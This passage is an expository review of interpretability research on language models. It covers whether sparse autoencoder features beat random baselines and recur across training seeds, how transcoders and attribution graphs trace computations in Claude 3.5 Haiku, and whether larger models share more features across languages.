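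They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted kinds. In one, the decoder directions were random and stayed fixed, though the encoder could still learn when to activate them. In another, the encoder was random and fixed, so that chance determined which texts would activate a feature most, while the thresholds and the decoder could learn. In the third, the decoder directions could move a little, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.)

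On a test like the one above, the labels of the trained SAE scored 0.90, and those of the SAE with nearly fixed directions scored 0.88. The table gives three other measures for one type of SAE, averaged over three training runs. Probing measures how accurately the single best feature identifies a concept, such as positive sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. Editing tests whether swapping some features of "Paris" for those of "Tokyo" makes the model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

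| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder directions random and fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random and fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline in Korznikov and colleagues matches the trained SAE on everything. Their headline claim that baselines match trained SAEs, with 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing, combines figures from different rows of their results. Across three sites in two language models, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons with baselines, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Labels scored worst with a random encoder, where chance determines which texts activate a feature, and only about 30% of those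 features scored above 0.7.

The best-performing version is also less random than it sounds. A direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still have one of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any random start having a similarity of at least 0.8 with a given concept is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out a close match to the concept but not a rough one. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31, the scores fell slightly, to 0.64 for probing and 0.68 for editing. All the baselines also take a trained model's activations as input, so a concept that Gemma represents can show up even in a poor dictionary. The experiment therefore gives a reason to doubt that a well-labelled feature is a unit the model itself uses, but no reason to think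 that Gemma lacks abstract concepts.

It also shows that selected examples of features prove little. Some of the best-scoring features in Korznikov and colleagues' restricted SAEs had labels such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". A researcher could present many such examples from a dictionary whose directions had barely moved from random ones.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data, vectors of 100 numbers built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more frequent than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, slightly above the 65% minimum that Templeton and colleagues report for Sonnet. But three types recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the TopK type recovered 43%, in each case mainly the most frequent ones. TopK recovered 99.9% when every feature was equally frequent,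 but its advantage did not carry over to Gemma's activations. The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike real concepts. Still, the test shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features.

Steering gives defenders of SAEs a better reply than any of these scores. The editing test uses a trained filter to choose a group of features to swap, so many imperfect features can succeed together. Templeton and colleagues changed how Sonnet described itself by steering only the bridge feature. A generous label can't cause that change, and steering couldn't produce it in a network with random weights, which predicts text very badly even when its activations are edited. So the bridge feature is connected to something Sonnet learned. Steering is weaker evidence that a feature is general, because a feature can push the output towards a concept without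 firing wherever the concept occurs.

### Same activations, different features

If SAE features were the model's own concepts, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on the 160-million-weight Pythia model. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They then paired the features of the two SAEs one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if the encoder and decoder directions gave the same pairing and both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared. The figure was 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B.

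With nine SAEs instead of two, about 35% of the features in each still had no match in any of the others. Some of these unmatched features had good labels. One, with a label score of 0.87, fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to single characters inside longer words. A reader who relied on the other SAE might never learn that the model distinguishes such names. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations but not a complete list of the features the model uses. Their conclusion bears on a wider dispute over whether canonical features exist.

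Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on the seventh layer of GPT-2 to see which features fail to recur. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a similar decoder direction. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Their test was looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignored the encoder, so the two studies' percentages are not directly comparable.

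The unstable features mostly concern spelling. Their labels include "the substring 'wr' at the start of words", while one stable feature's label covers words related to peace and calmness. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the unstable features' labels and 11% of the stable ones'. Given only the labels, GPT-5 correctly sorted 88 of 100 into the two groups. Deleting unstable features also damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far less than deleting stable ones, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable ones. This answers the sceptics well, because the features that appear in some runs but not others are mostly not the abstract ones. But stable features also fire more than twice as often on average, so an abstract feature for a rare idea might still be unstable.

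Even the unstable features have some structure. Gerasimov and colleagues found that they lie mostly in a subspace, a limited part of the activation space, that is much the same from run to run. The features can still differ between runs, just as two surveyors can describe the same map with different axes, one using north and east and the other north-east and south-east. In an artificial test with 100 known features, 20 of which shared a single plane, the SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but each of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. Where one does, the model has a reproducible structure, but a label attached to one axis describes something the SAE introduced.

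Stability also distinguishes a trained model from a random one better than label scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, although many labels still scored well. Their results may understate the stability of Sonnet's features. In their tests, the older ReLU type of SAE, which Templeton and colleagues used, had 81% stable features and 0.3% unstable ones, though it explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. But Sonnet's dictionaries were far wider, and Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries share fewer features between runs.

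The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. The small-data SAEs reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference. But for one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features closely matched the reference at 5 million activations, and 29% did at 50 million. An SAE can therefore do well on the usual measures long before its features stop changing with more data.

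Label scores didn't rise steadily with more data and sometimes fell. They depended more clearly on which activations the researchers chose for training the SAE. Choosing activations that differed as much as possible from one another gave higher label scores than choosing at random in 79% of matched comparisons, but it made reconstruction worse. The language model was the same in both cases, so the higher scores came from that choice.

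Rescaling the activations can also change the features an SAE finds, even when it loses no information. An SAE minimises squared error, so if one direction in the data is 100 times as large as another, the same relative error in it counts 10,000 times as much. Xiao and Wilson (2026) showed this effect in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, using artificial data with known features. Removing the scaling raised the average similarity between the SAE's features and the true ones from 0.51 to 0.91, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.48 when they generated the data differently. With a real language model, nobody knows in advance which scaling is right.

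### Objections that depend on model size

Most of these results concern SAEs in general, because the researchers varied the SAE and kept the language model fixed. A flaw that exaggerates abstraction equally in every model can't create a trend from small models to large ones, so these results undermine the comparison between sizes only if the flaw grows with the model or with the dictionary that researchers build for it.

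In experiments by Heap and colleagues, label scores rose with model size for the random versions as well as the trained ones. The random versions of the smallest model scored lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. A larger random network has learned no more than a small one, so learning can't explain the rise in its scores. Heap and colleagues suspect that the dictionaries caused it. They made each dictionary 64 times as wide as the activation vector is long, so larger models had wider dictionaries, whose more specific features may be easier to recognise. Better label scores in a larger model are therefore not evidence that it has formed clearer concepts.

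The seed results are harder to attribute to model size. The proportion of features shared across seeds fell from 42% in Pythia to 30% in Llama, but Llama's dictionary was four times as wide, and Paulo and Belrose found that width alone reduces sharing within one model. Gerasimov and colleagues found a large group of stable features and a smaller group of unstable ones in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Pythia.

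A study of very simple features offers some support for the opposing view, though its results also depend on the SAE. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted features that fire on one word and its variants. These made up 1.48% of a layer's dictionary in GPT-2, 0.47% in Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% in Gemma 2 9B, as one would expect if larger models relied less on exact wording. The two Gemma models also have the same tokenizer, SAE type and dictionary width. But the share in Llama 3.1 8B, whose SAEs come from a different group, was 46 times lower than in the similarly sized Gemma 2 9B, while the two Gemma models differ only about threefold.

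Part of the Llama gap comes from the counting method, which relies on activation values that were altered when Llama's SAEs were converted. A second method, which compares decoder directions with the vectors for individual words, found 2,872 single-word features in Llama. Deleting single-word features lowered the model's score for the word in 178 of 208 tests across layers and SAEs, so these features affect the output. With the Llama SAEs, though, the word recovered to near its former rank in 96–98% of cases. Even evidence from interventions can therefore vary with the SAE, and a comparison of model sizes needs the same type of SAE for each model.

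The selection of examples also favours large models. Bricken and colleagues looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096 features, while the largest Sonnet dictionary had roughly 12 million working ones. If one feature in a million looked strikingly abstract by luck, Sonnet's dictionary would contain about twelve, and the chance of finding even one in the small dictionary would be about 0.4%. Sensitivity is a further problem, because if larger models do have more abstract features, a larger share of their dictionaries will have labels whose coverage nobody has measured.

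## The view that readable concepts do not make computation readable

The previous section's objections concern whether an SAE's features are the language model's own concepts. A reader could set those objections aside, accept every label as accurate, and still find the model opaque. We can know which concepts are active without knowing how the model arrived at them, what it does with them, or whether it would do the same on another prompt.

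Claude 3 Sonnet's answer to the Kobe Bryant prompt, "Sacramento", depended most on features for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. This list fits two accounts. The more natural one is a chain, in which Bryant leads to the Lakers, the Lakers to Los Angeles, Los Angeles to California, and California to its capital. In the cruder one, each feature raises the score of "Sacramento" a little by itself, because texts about California, capitals or basketball often mention the city, which has its own professional team. In that case Sonnet would never have worked out which state Bryant played in.

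We can know three different things about a model. Its vocabulary on a prompt is the set of active features, with their labels. Its mechanism on that prompt is the set of causal links that lead to the output, including which features raise or lower which others and by how much. Its policy is what it does across all possible prompts, including those nobody has tried. The two accounts of "Sacramento" have the same vocabulary but different mechanisms, and they predict different policies. If Sonnet follows the chain, it should also succeed with an obscure player if it represents his team, but if it relies on loose associations, it should often fail.

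### Attribution and ablation

Templeton and colleagues measured a feature's effect on an answer in two ways. Ablation sets the feature to zero and records how much the answer's score changes, which takes a separate run for every feature. Attribution estimates the same change for all features at once. In the notation used earlier, the attribution of feature i is

f_i(x) · (W_dec,i · g),

where g is the gradient, a list of how fast the answer's score changes as each number in the activation vector changes. The formula assumes that the score would go on changing at that rate all the way down to zero.

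A feature's attribution often differs from the effect of ablating it. Attribution multiplies the feature's activation by the rate at which the score changes at that activation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activation is 4 and that the score rises by one point per unit of activation up to 3 and then stays flat. A small change at 4 makes no difference, so the attribution is 0, but ablating the feature lowers the score by 3. If the score instead rises only above 3, the attribution is 4 and the ablation effect is 1. In the case studies of Templeton and colleagues, the two measures had a correlation of about 0.8, so attribution is a good way to choose which features to ablate, though it doesn't replace ablating them.

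Both measures connect a feature to the answer, not to other features. The method could not have connected the features here because the SAE reads a single layer. The model computes every vector at that layer from the layers below it, so none of the five features can have caused any of the others. More broadly, Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to check whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations.

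### What a feature reads and writes

A feature's weights contain some causal information that its label lacks. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat each feature as an encoder that reads from the residual stream and a decoder direction that the feature writes into it. They compare the encoder with the model's input vector for every token to find the words that should switch the feature on. They compare the decoder direction with the output vector for every token to find the words that the feature makes more likely. This requires no text and no labelling model. For example, one feature at layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B makes "freezer", "refrigeration" and "chilled" more likely.

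Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic if its top words are spelled alike, have similar vectors in the model, and receive most of the feature's influence. On the output side, about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B pass all three tests. The thresholds are set from each model's own features, so the similar shares don't show that model size makes no difference. To check that the weights predict real effects, they set 100 semantic features per layer to zero in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared each with a non-semantic feature that was active at the same position and wrote with similar strength. Removing the semantic feature changed the score of its top word more in 88–100% of the pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1, against 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features.

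This is a more informative description than a label, but it works best for the least abstract features. In the Gemma models, the share of semantic features is high in the first layers, falls through the middle and rises again near the end. Liu and Deng also find that features have the most influence on attention, that is, on which positions the next layer draws information from, in the middle layers. Templeton and colleagues looked for abstract features in Sonnet at the same depth. So even if an abstract feature has a good label, much of its effect may come from directing attention, which the label doesn't describe.

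A feature's role can also depend on its layer. Cho and colleagues found that deleting single-word features in early layers disrupted the layers that followed, while deleting them in late layers changed the output directly.

### From autoencoders to transcoders

To follow a chain such as Bryant to California, researchers need features at many layers and the links between them. These links are hard to compute with SAEs because the signal from one feature to another passes through non-linear feed-forward blocks, where the effect of one feature depends on what else is active.

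A transcoder avoids this by imitating the block itself. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes an SAE as learning to reproduce its own input, f(x) ≈ x, and a transcoder as learning to reproduce the block's output for that input, f(x) ≈ MLP(x). MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is another name for a feed-forward block.

Suppose a block writes "Austin" only when "Texas" and "capital" are both present, each at strength 1. An SAE trained on the block's input would find "Texas" and "capital", and one trained on its output would find "Austin". Neither would contain the rule that connects the two inputs to the output. A transcoder could learn the rule as a single feature whose encoder adds the two strengths and whose threshold is 1.5. The feature would stay off when only one concept is present, because the sum is 1, and would write "Austin" when both are present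 and the sum is 2.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a variant called the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's block and of every later block:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ · x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_(k ≤ ℓ) W_dec,k→ℓ · a_k

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream that block ℓ reads, a_ℓ holds the activations of the features at that layer, and ŷ_ℓ is the estimated output of the block. Training minimises the squared difference between the estimated and true outputs, summed over all layers, plus a penalty that keeps the number of active features small. Ameisen and colleagues trained these transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

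### Building an attribution graph

The transcoder makes it possible to draw a diagram of the computation on one prompt, called an attribution graph. The procedure has five steps.

1. Swap every feed-forward block for the transcoder's estimate of it. The result is the replacement model, which still uses the original model's attention heads.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) and the factors it uses to rescale its vectors, and hold both fixed.
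3. At every layer and token, add back the difference between the block's true output and the transcoder's estimate. This correction is called an error node.
4. Draw a node for each input token, active feature, error and likely next token, and an arrow for each direct effect of one node on another.
5. Prune the graph, which means deleting the nodes and arrows that matter least to the output.

With attention and rescaling fixed, the direct effects on a feature add up. The strength of the arrow from feature s to feature t is the activation of s times a fixed weight, a_s · w_s→t, and t is active only if the arrows into it sum to more than its threshold. Suppose that "say Austin", a feature that promotes the word "Austin", receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from "Texas", 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from "say a capital" and −0.3 from an error node. If its threshold is 1, the feature's activation is the sum, 2.9. Without "Texas"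 the sum would be 0.9 and the feature would be off. The graph therefore shows how much each cause contributed, which a list of active features does not.

Pruning is necessary because even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues rescale the arrows into each node, ignoring their signs, so that they add up to 1, and collect them in a matrix A. The influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is then

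B = A + A² + A³ + …

If "Texas" gets 60% of its input from "Dallas", and "say Austin" gets 50% of its input from "Texas" and 10% directly from "Dallas", then the influence of "Dallas" on "say Austin" is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4. The default setting keeps the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output. This removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the arrows.

For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues give graphs of 236, 137, 55 and 27 nodes. Completeness, the share of the input to the important nodes that a graph accounts for, falls from 0.87 for the largest graph to 0.58 for the smallest. A person can take in 27 nodes, but that graph leaves over 40% of the input unexplained.

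The researchers still merge features by hand, grouping those that play the same role on the prompt into "supernodes". Most of the published diagrams show supernodes instead of individual features. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Haiku. In their introductory example, Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate features that promote naming a capital, and both paths lead to "say Austin". The graph also links "Dallas" directly to "Austin", so the two-step inference exists alongside a shortcut.

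The graph describes the replacement model, and Haiku itself might work differently. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested it in Haiku, having chosen their labels and groups beforehand. They forced a group of features to a negative multiple of its original value and observed the rest:

- Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital". Haiku then named the capitals of other states.
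- Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" and left "Texas" largely unchanged.
- Suppressing "say a capital" made Haiku complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

They then replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and found the "California" features that replaced the "Texas" features. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the original prompt and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". For some substitutes that were not US states, they had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer.

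Ameisen and colleagues point out that a direct link between two features is almost certain to pass such a test, because the experiment uses the same fixed attention patterns and weights as the graph. The weakening of "Texas" was therefore close to guaranteed, and the effects further along, above all on Haiku's output, are more informative. The swap alone doesn't prove a chain either, since "California" might raise "Sacramento" by association alone. But suppressing "Dallas" left Haiku naming capitals of the wrong states, as one would expect if it had lost the information about the state and kept the rest of the question. There is no comparable evidence of what led to "California" in Sonnet's answer about Bryant.

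Other groups have since found similar circuits. *ADAG* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model, also recalls the state first and then its capital. It notes that people had established these results by interpreting graphs by hand, and it tries to automate this work by clustering the nodes and having a language model describe the clusters. Anthropic has released tools for tracing circuits in small open models, including Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and other organisations.

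*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) uses another of Haiku's graphs to argue that the links matter as much as the features. A patient who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe abdominal pain, a mild headache and nausea, and Haiku must suggest what to ask her next. The graph runs through features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, to that condition's other symptoms, rather than showing a superficial match between her symptoms and a question. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku's leading suggestion became a question about decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis involving the biliary system. A list of active features would have included preeclampsia whether or not Haiku used it to choose the question.

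### How faithful the replacement is

Error nodes guarantee that an attribution graph exactly matches the model's output on the prompt it was built for, so the match is no evidence for the graph. A harder test is to run the replacement model without corrections and check whether it still predicts the same next token as the original. Ameisen and colleagues did this for the 18-layer model. To keep easy cases from inflating the result, they used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. With the largest transcoder, the two models agreed on 50% of the prompts.

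They give no such figure for Haiku, but they do compare how well the transcoders reconstruct the outputs of the blocks.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Ameisen and colleagues describe Haiku's features as often richer than the smaller model's, but those features give a less complete account of how Haiku works. Haiku's transcoder has three times as many features as the smaller model's, uses more of them on each token, and still leaves nearly twice as much unexplained.

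Even if the two models agreed on outputs, they might not compute them in the same way. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the graphs' predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features influence which. They also changed activations in both the original model and the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects in the two models had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences compounded over more layers, especially in the size of the effects. Larger transcoders reconstruct the blocks better, but they did slightly worse on direction and considerably worse on size.

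The share of prompts on which the method helps is stronger evidence than any of these measures. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that the published examples are the successes. Even these cover only a small part of what happens inside Haiku. The estimate depends on the judgment of a few expert readers and on which prompts they chose. But they could look up the active features in the same dictionary for the other three quarters. If naming the concepts were enough to understand the computation, the success rate should have been much higher.

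### What the graphs leave out

The method's largest omission is attention. It copies the attention patterns from the original run, so a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues describe a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". Models often complete such a text by finding the previous "Aunt" and copying the word after it. Haiku's graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally".

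The problem is worse when the whole task is choosing what to attend to. Asked in which year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, Haiku correctly answers B. The graph attributes this mostly to a feature that activates on tokens after "(B)", but doesn't show how Haiku picked out 1945. The researchers found by hand three features that seem to mark the correct option, and experiments confirmed that these matter, but the steps connecting them to the answer remain partly a guess.

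Error nodes can also hide the mechanism. They have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to an error node stops there. In one representative graph for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output traces back to the input tokens, and the rest starts at error nodes. In an example from Haiku, a user writes in scrambled capitals and misspelled words to ask for a program that steals passwords, and the model refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so it is impossible to trace where the refusal came from. Unusual inputs like this are poorly represented in the transcoder's training data, but a person checking for misuse would most want to understand them.

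Graphs also contain only active features, although an inactive one can decide the outcome. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing that these features are off. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". That works if one already suspects what to compare, but tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt.

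### From one prompt to a policy

An attribution graph covers a single prompt. To learn a model's policy, one would want the connections between features that hold on every prompt, which Ameisen and colleagues call global weights. The simplest version, which can be computed without a prompt, sums the earlier feature's decoder directions over the layers in between and takes the dot product with the later feature's encoder.

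These weights are mostly hard to read. Millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly every pair has some connection, including pairs that never activate together. In the 18-layer model, many of the strongest connections to a feature that promotes the names of games had no clear relation to games. Ameisen and colleagues got a more sensible list by weighting each connection by how often the two features are active together. But this correction hides inhibition, because a feature that always suppresses another is never active at the same time as it. The global weights also leave out connections that run through attention.

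Arithmetic is the exception. There are only 10,000 prompts of the form a + b with both numbers from 0 to 99, so Ameisen and colleagues could plot exactly when each feature activates. For 36 + 59, one path works out the last digit and others estimate the size of the sum. On the last-digit path, a feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 activates features for sums that end in 5. Other features combine this digit with an estimate of about 92 to produce 95. The same connections appear in the global weights, so the researchers learned a rule that covers many prompts.

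Even this rule makes imperfect predictions. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, Haiku answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit and kept the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The researchers also mislabelled several features when they looked only at ordinary text, for example mistaking the "6 plus 9" feature for one that detects sums ending in 5. They expected such mistakes to be much more common for less clear-cut subjects such as refusals, where dozens of features differ slightly in meaning and nobody can list all the inputs.

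Failing to find a harmful mechanism is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't have one. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation, and that finding nothing harmful should lower one's estimate of the danger only slightly.

### Do abstract features shorten the graph?

Someone who thinks that larger models are more readable could reply that abstraction also makes mechanisms easier to read, because one abstract feature can replace several nodes in a graph. For example, in the acronym prompt, the 18-layer model has to complete the initials of an invented "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features activate on "Digital", each for the word in different cases and contexts, and all three act on the same later features because the word begins with D. A single feature for words that begin with D would replace these three nodes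 with one. Researchers already merge such nodes by hand when they form supernodes, and a model with more abstract features might need less of this merging.

Haiku offers some support for the idea that general mechanisms make computation easier to read, since understanding a mechanism once helps wherever it recurs. Substituting California for Texas worked because the later part of the circuit accepts different states, so a reader who understands it for Dallas has a good idea of what happens for Oakland. Lindsey and colleagues also found that Haiku uses the same features for written sums and for quite different texts that happen to require an addition. They believe this generality emerged with model scale, as did Haiku's greater sharing of features across languages.

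The best measurements of graph length compare dictionaries, not language models. Ameisen and colleagues give two graphs of the 18-layer model for the prompt "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", one made with a cross-layer transcoder and one with a separate transcoder for each layer. The average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate transcoders, though both had 10 million features. Cross-layer transcoders shorten paths partly by merging repeated features. The separate transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. In the longer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features also reinforced one another over several layers. If the model does the same, the shorter graph is easier to read because it omits part of the mechanism.

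Ameisen and colleagues found that features became less general as they widened the transcoder's dictionary. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a general feature for saying the word, which should be active on all twelve. They found none. A smaller dictionary would give more general features but capture less of the computation. So a larger model might have a general concept of "during" and still produce a graph full of specific features, because the model's complexity led researchers to use a wide dictionary.

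The difference between the two Anthropic models also counts against this reply. For a ten-token prompt, the averages in the table imply about 880 active features in the 18-layer model and 2,350 in Haiku, which gives Haiku about seven times as many possible pairs of features. Part of this difference comes from choices about width and sparsity, since Ameisen and colleagues set the sparsity penalty differently for the two models. A fair test would trace the same prompts through a small and a large model from one family, using transcoders with the same reconstruction error, and count the nodes needed for the same completeness. If abstraction makes mechanisms easier to read, the larger model should need fewer nodes on tasks that both models can do.

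## Do larger models share more features across languages?

Translations offer the cleanest test of whether larger models have more abstract features. The most often cited result, from Anthropic in March 2025, is that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model does. But sharing need not increase with size, and even if it does, the shared features could still favour English. The evidence that models share features across languages at all is much stronger than the evidence on either of these questions.

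### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku complete a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and drew an attribution graph for each. The three graphs look much alike. Features for smallness and antonyms lead to features for largeness, while other features, such as one for an opening quotation mark in French text, track which language the answer should be in. Of the 27 features the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 survived pruning in all three graphs, so the features that mattered most to the answer varied a good deal with the language.

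Lindsey and colleagues then changed one part of the computation at a time:

- They suppressed the antonym features and switched on synonym features taken from an English prompt. Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used.
- They replaced features for small size with features for heat, again taken from English. Haiku gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- They replaced the features that detect the language. Haiku gave the same answer in a different language.

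The synonym features had to be about four times as strong as in ordinary text before they changed the answer, and this threshold was fairly consistent across the languages. These experiments are better evidence of sharing than a list of active features, because someone who learned what the antonym features do in English could correctly predict their effect in Chinese. But the experiments cover only one kind of short, simple question, and the link from antonyms to largeness seems to run through attention, which the graphs leave out.

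### How Anthropic compared the two models

To find out how common such sharing is, Lindsey and colleagues collected paragraphs on a wide range of topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. They recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each paragraph, then calculated the overlap between translations for each pair of languages at each layer. As a baseline, they calculated the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

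Chance alone would give a baseline near zero, because if every paragraph activated a random 5,000 of Haiku's 30 million features, two paragraphs would share fewer than one on average. Any higher baseline comes from features that fire on all sorts of text, such as those for punctuation, so only overlap above the baseline reflects meaning.

The features were highly specific to each language in the first and last layers and more widely shared in the middle layers. Haiku's features overlapped more across languages than the smaller model's, and the increase was especially notable for English with Chinese and French with Chinese. This strengthens the result because a model could share features between English and French by responding to the letters and spellings they have in common, but it can't do that between English and Chinese.

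The comparison is hard to interpret because Anthropic gives few details about it. Its article mentions only "a smaller model", and where Lindsey and colleagues report the result, they do not give that model's size, the width of its dictionary, or the mix of languages in its training text. Anthropic has not published Haiku's size either. The smaller model may be the 18-layer research model that Ameisen and colleagues traced. If so, its largest dictionary was a third as wide as Haiku's and had a smaller reconstruction error.

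These differences could bias the result in either direction. Haiku's wider dictionary probably has more specific features, which would lower its overlap and make the true difference larger than the measured one. But Haiku is a commercial model that serves users in dozens of languages, and a research model may have seen much less French and Chinese. More multilingual training could raise Haiku's overlap even if size had no effect.

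A ratio between two models also doesn't show how much either model shares across languages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paragraph activates 1,000 features in each of two languages. If 200 are common to both languages in one model, the overlap is 200 of 1,800 distinct features, or 0.11. If 400 are common in a second model, the overlap is 400 of 1,600, or 0.25. The second model shares more than twice as much by this measure, yet 600 of the 1,000 features active in each language are still not active in the other. Two models are also too few to establish a trend.

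### Longer texts overlap more

In September 2025, Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee returned to this measurement in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. They had noticed that the overlap between translations increases with the length of the text. One explanation is that the model builds a fuller representation of the content as it processes more text, and this representation is much the same in every language. The other is that features unrelated to meaning dominate the score, including some that fire weakly because the model is uncertain or the dictionary is imperfect, and others that respond to position in the text.

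Spurious features could produce such a rise. Suppose each feature in a dictionary fires at random on 1% of tokens. The chance that a given feature fires somewhere in a text of n tokens is q = 1 − 0.99ⁿ. It is active in both of two texts with probability q² and in at least one with probability 2q − q², so the expected overlap is about q/(2 − q), whatever the texts are about. That is 0.10 for texts of 20 tokens and 0.76 for texts of 200 tokens.

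Jermyn and Gurnee separated the two explanations by comparing the first and last sentences of paragraphs. These have about the same length on average, so random firing should produce the same overlap in both. If the model instead builds a richer representation as it processes a paragraph, the last sentence should overlap more with its translation than the first does. In paired English and French paragraphs, the last sentences did overlap more. Between unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. This also fits the idea that the representation grows richer, since richer representations of different subjects should have less in common.

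The result for unrelated sentences may have a simpler explanation, because features that mark the beginning of a document would be active in every first sentence and raise the overlap there. But such features would also raise the overlap between a first sentence and its translation, and first sentences overlapped with their translations less than last sentences did. The comparison of translations is therefore the stronger evidence that understanding builds up with context. Anthropic asks readers to treat these monthly updates like preliminary results that a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

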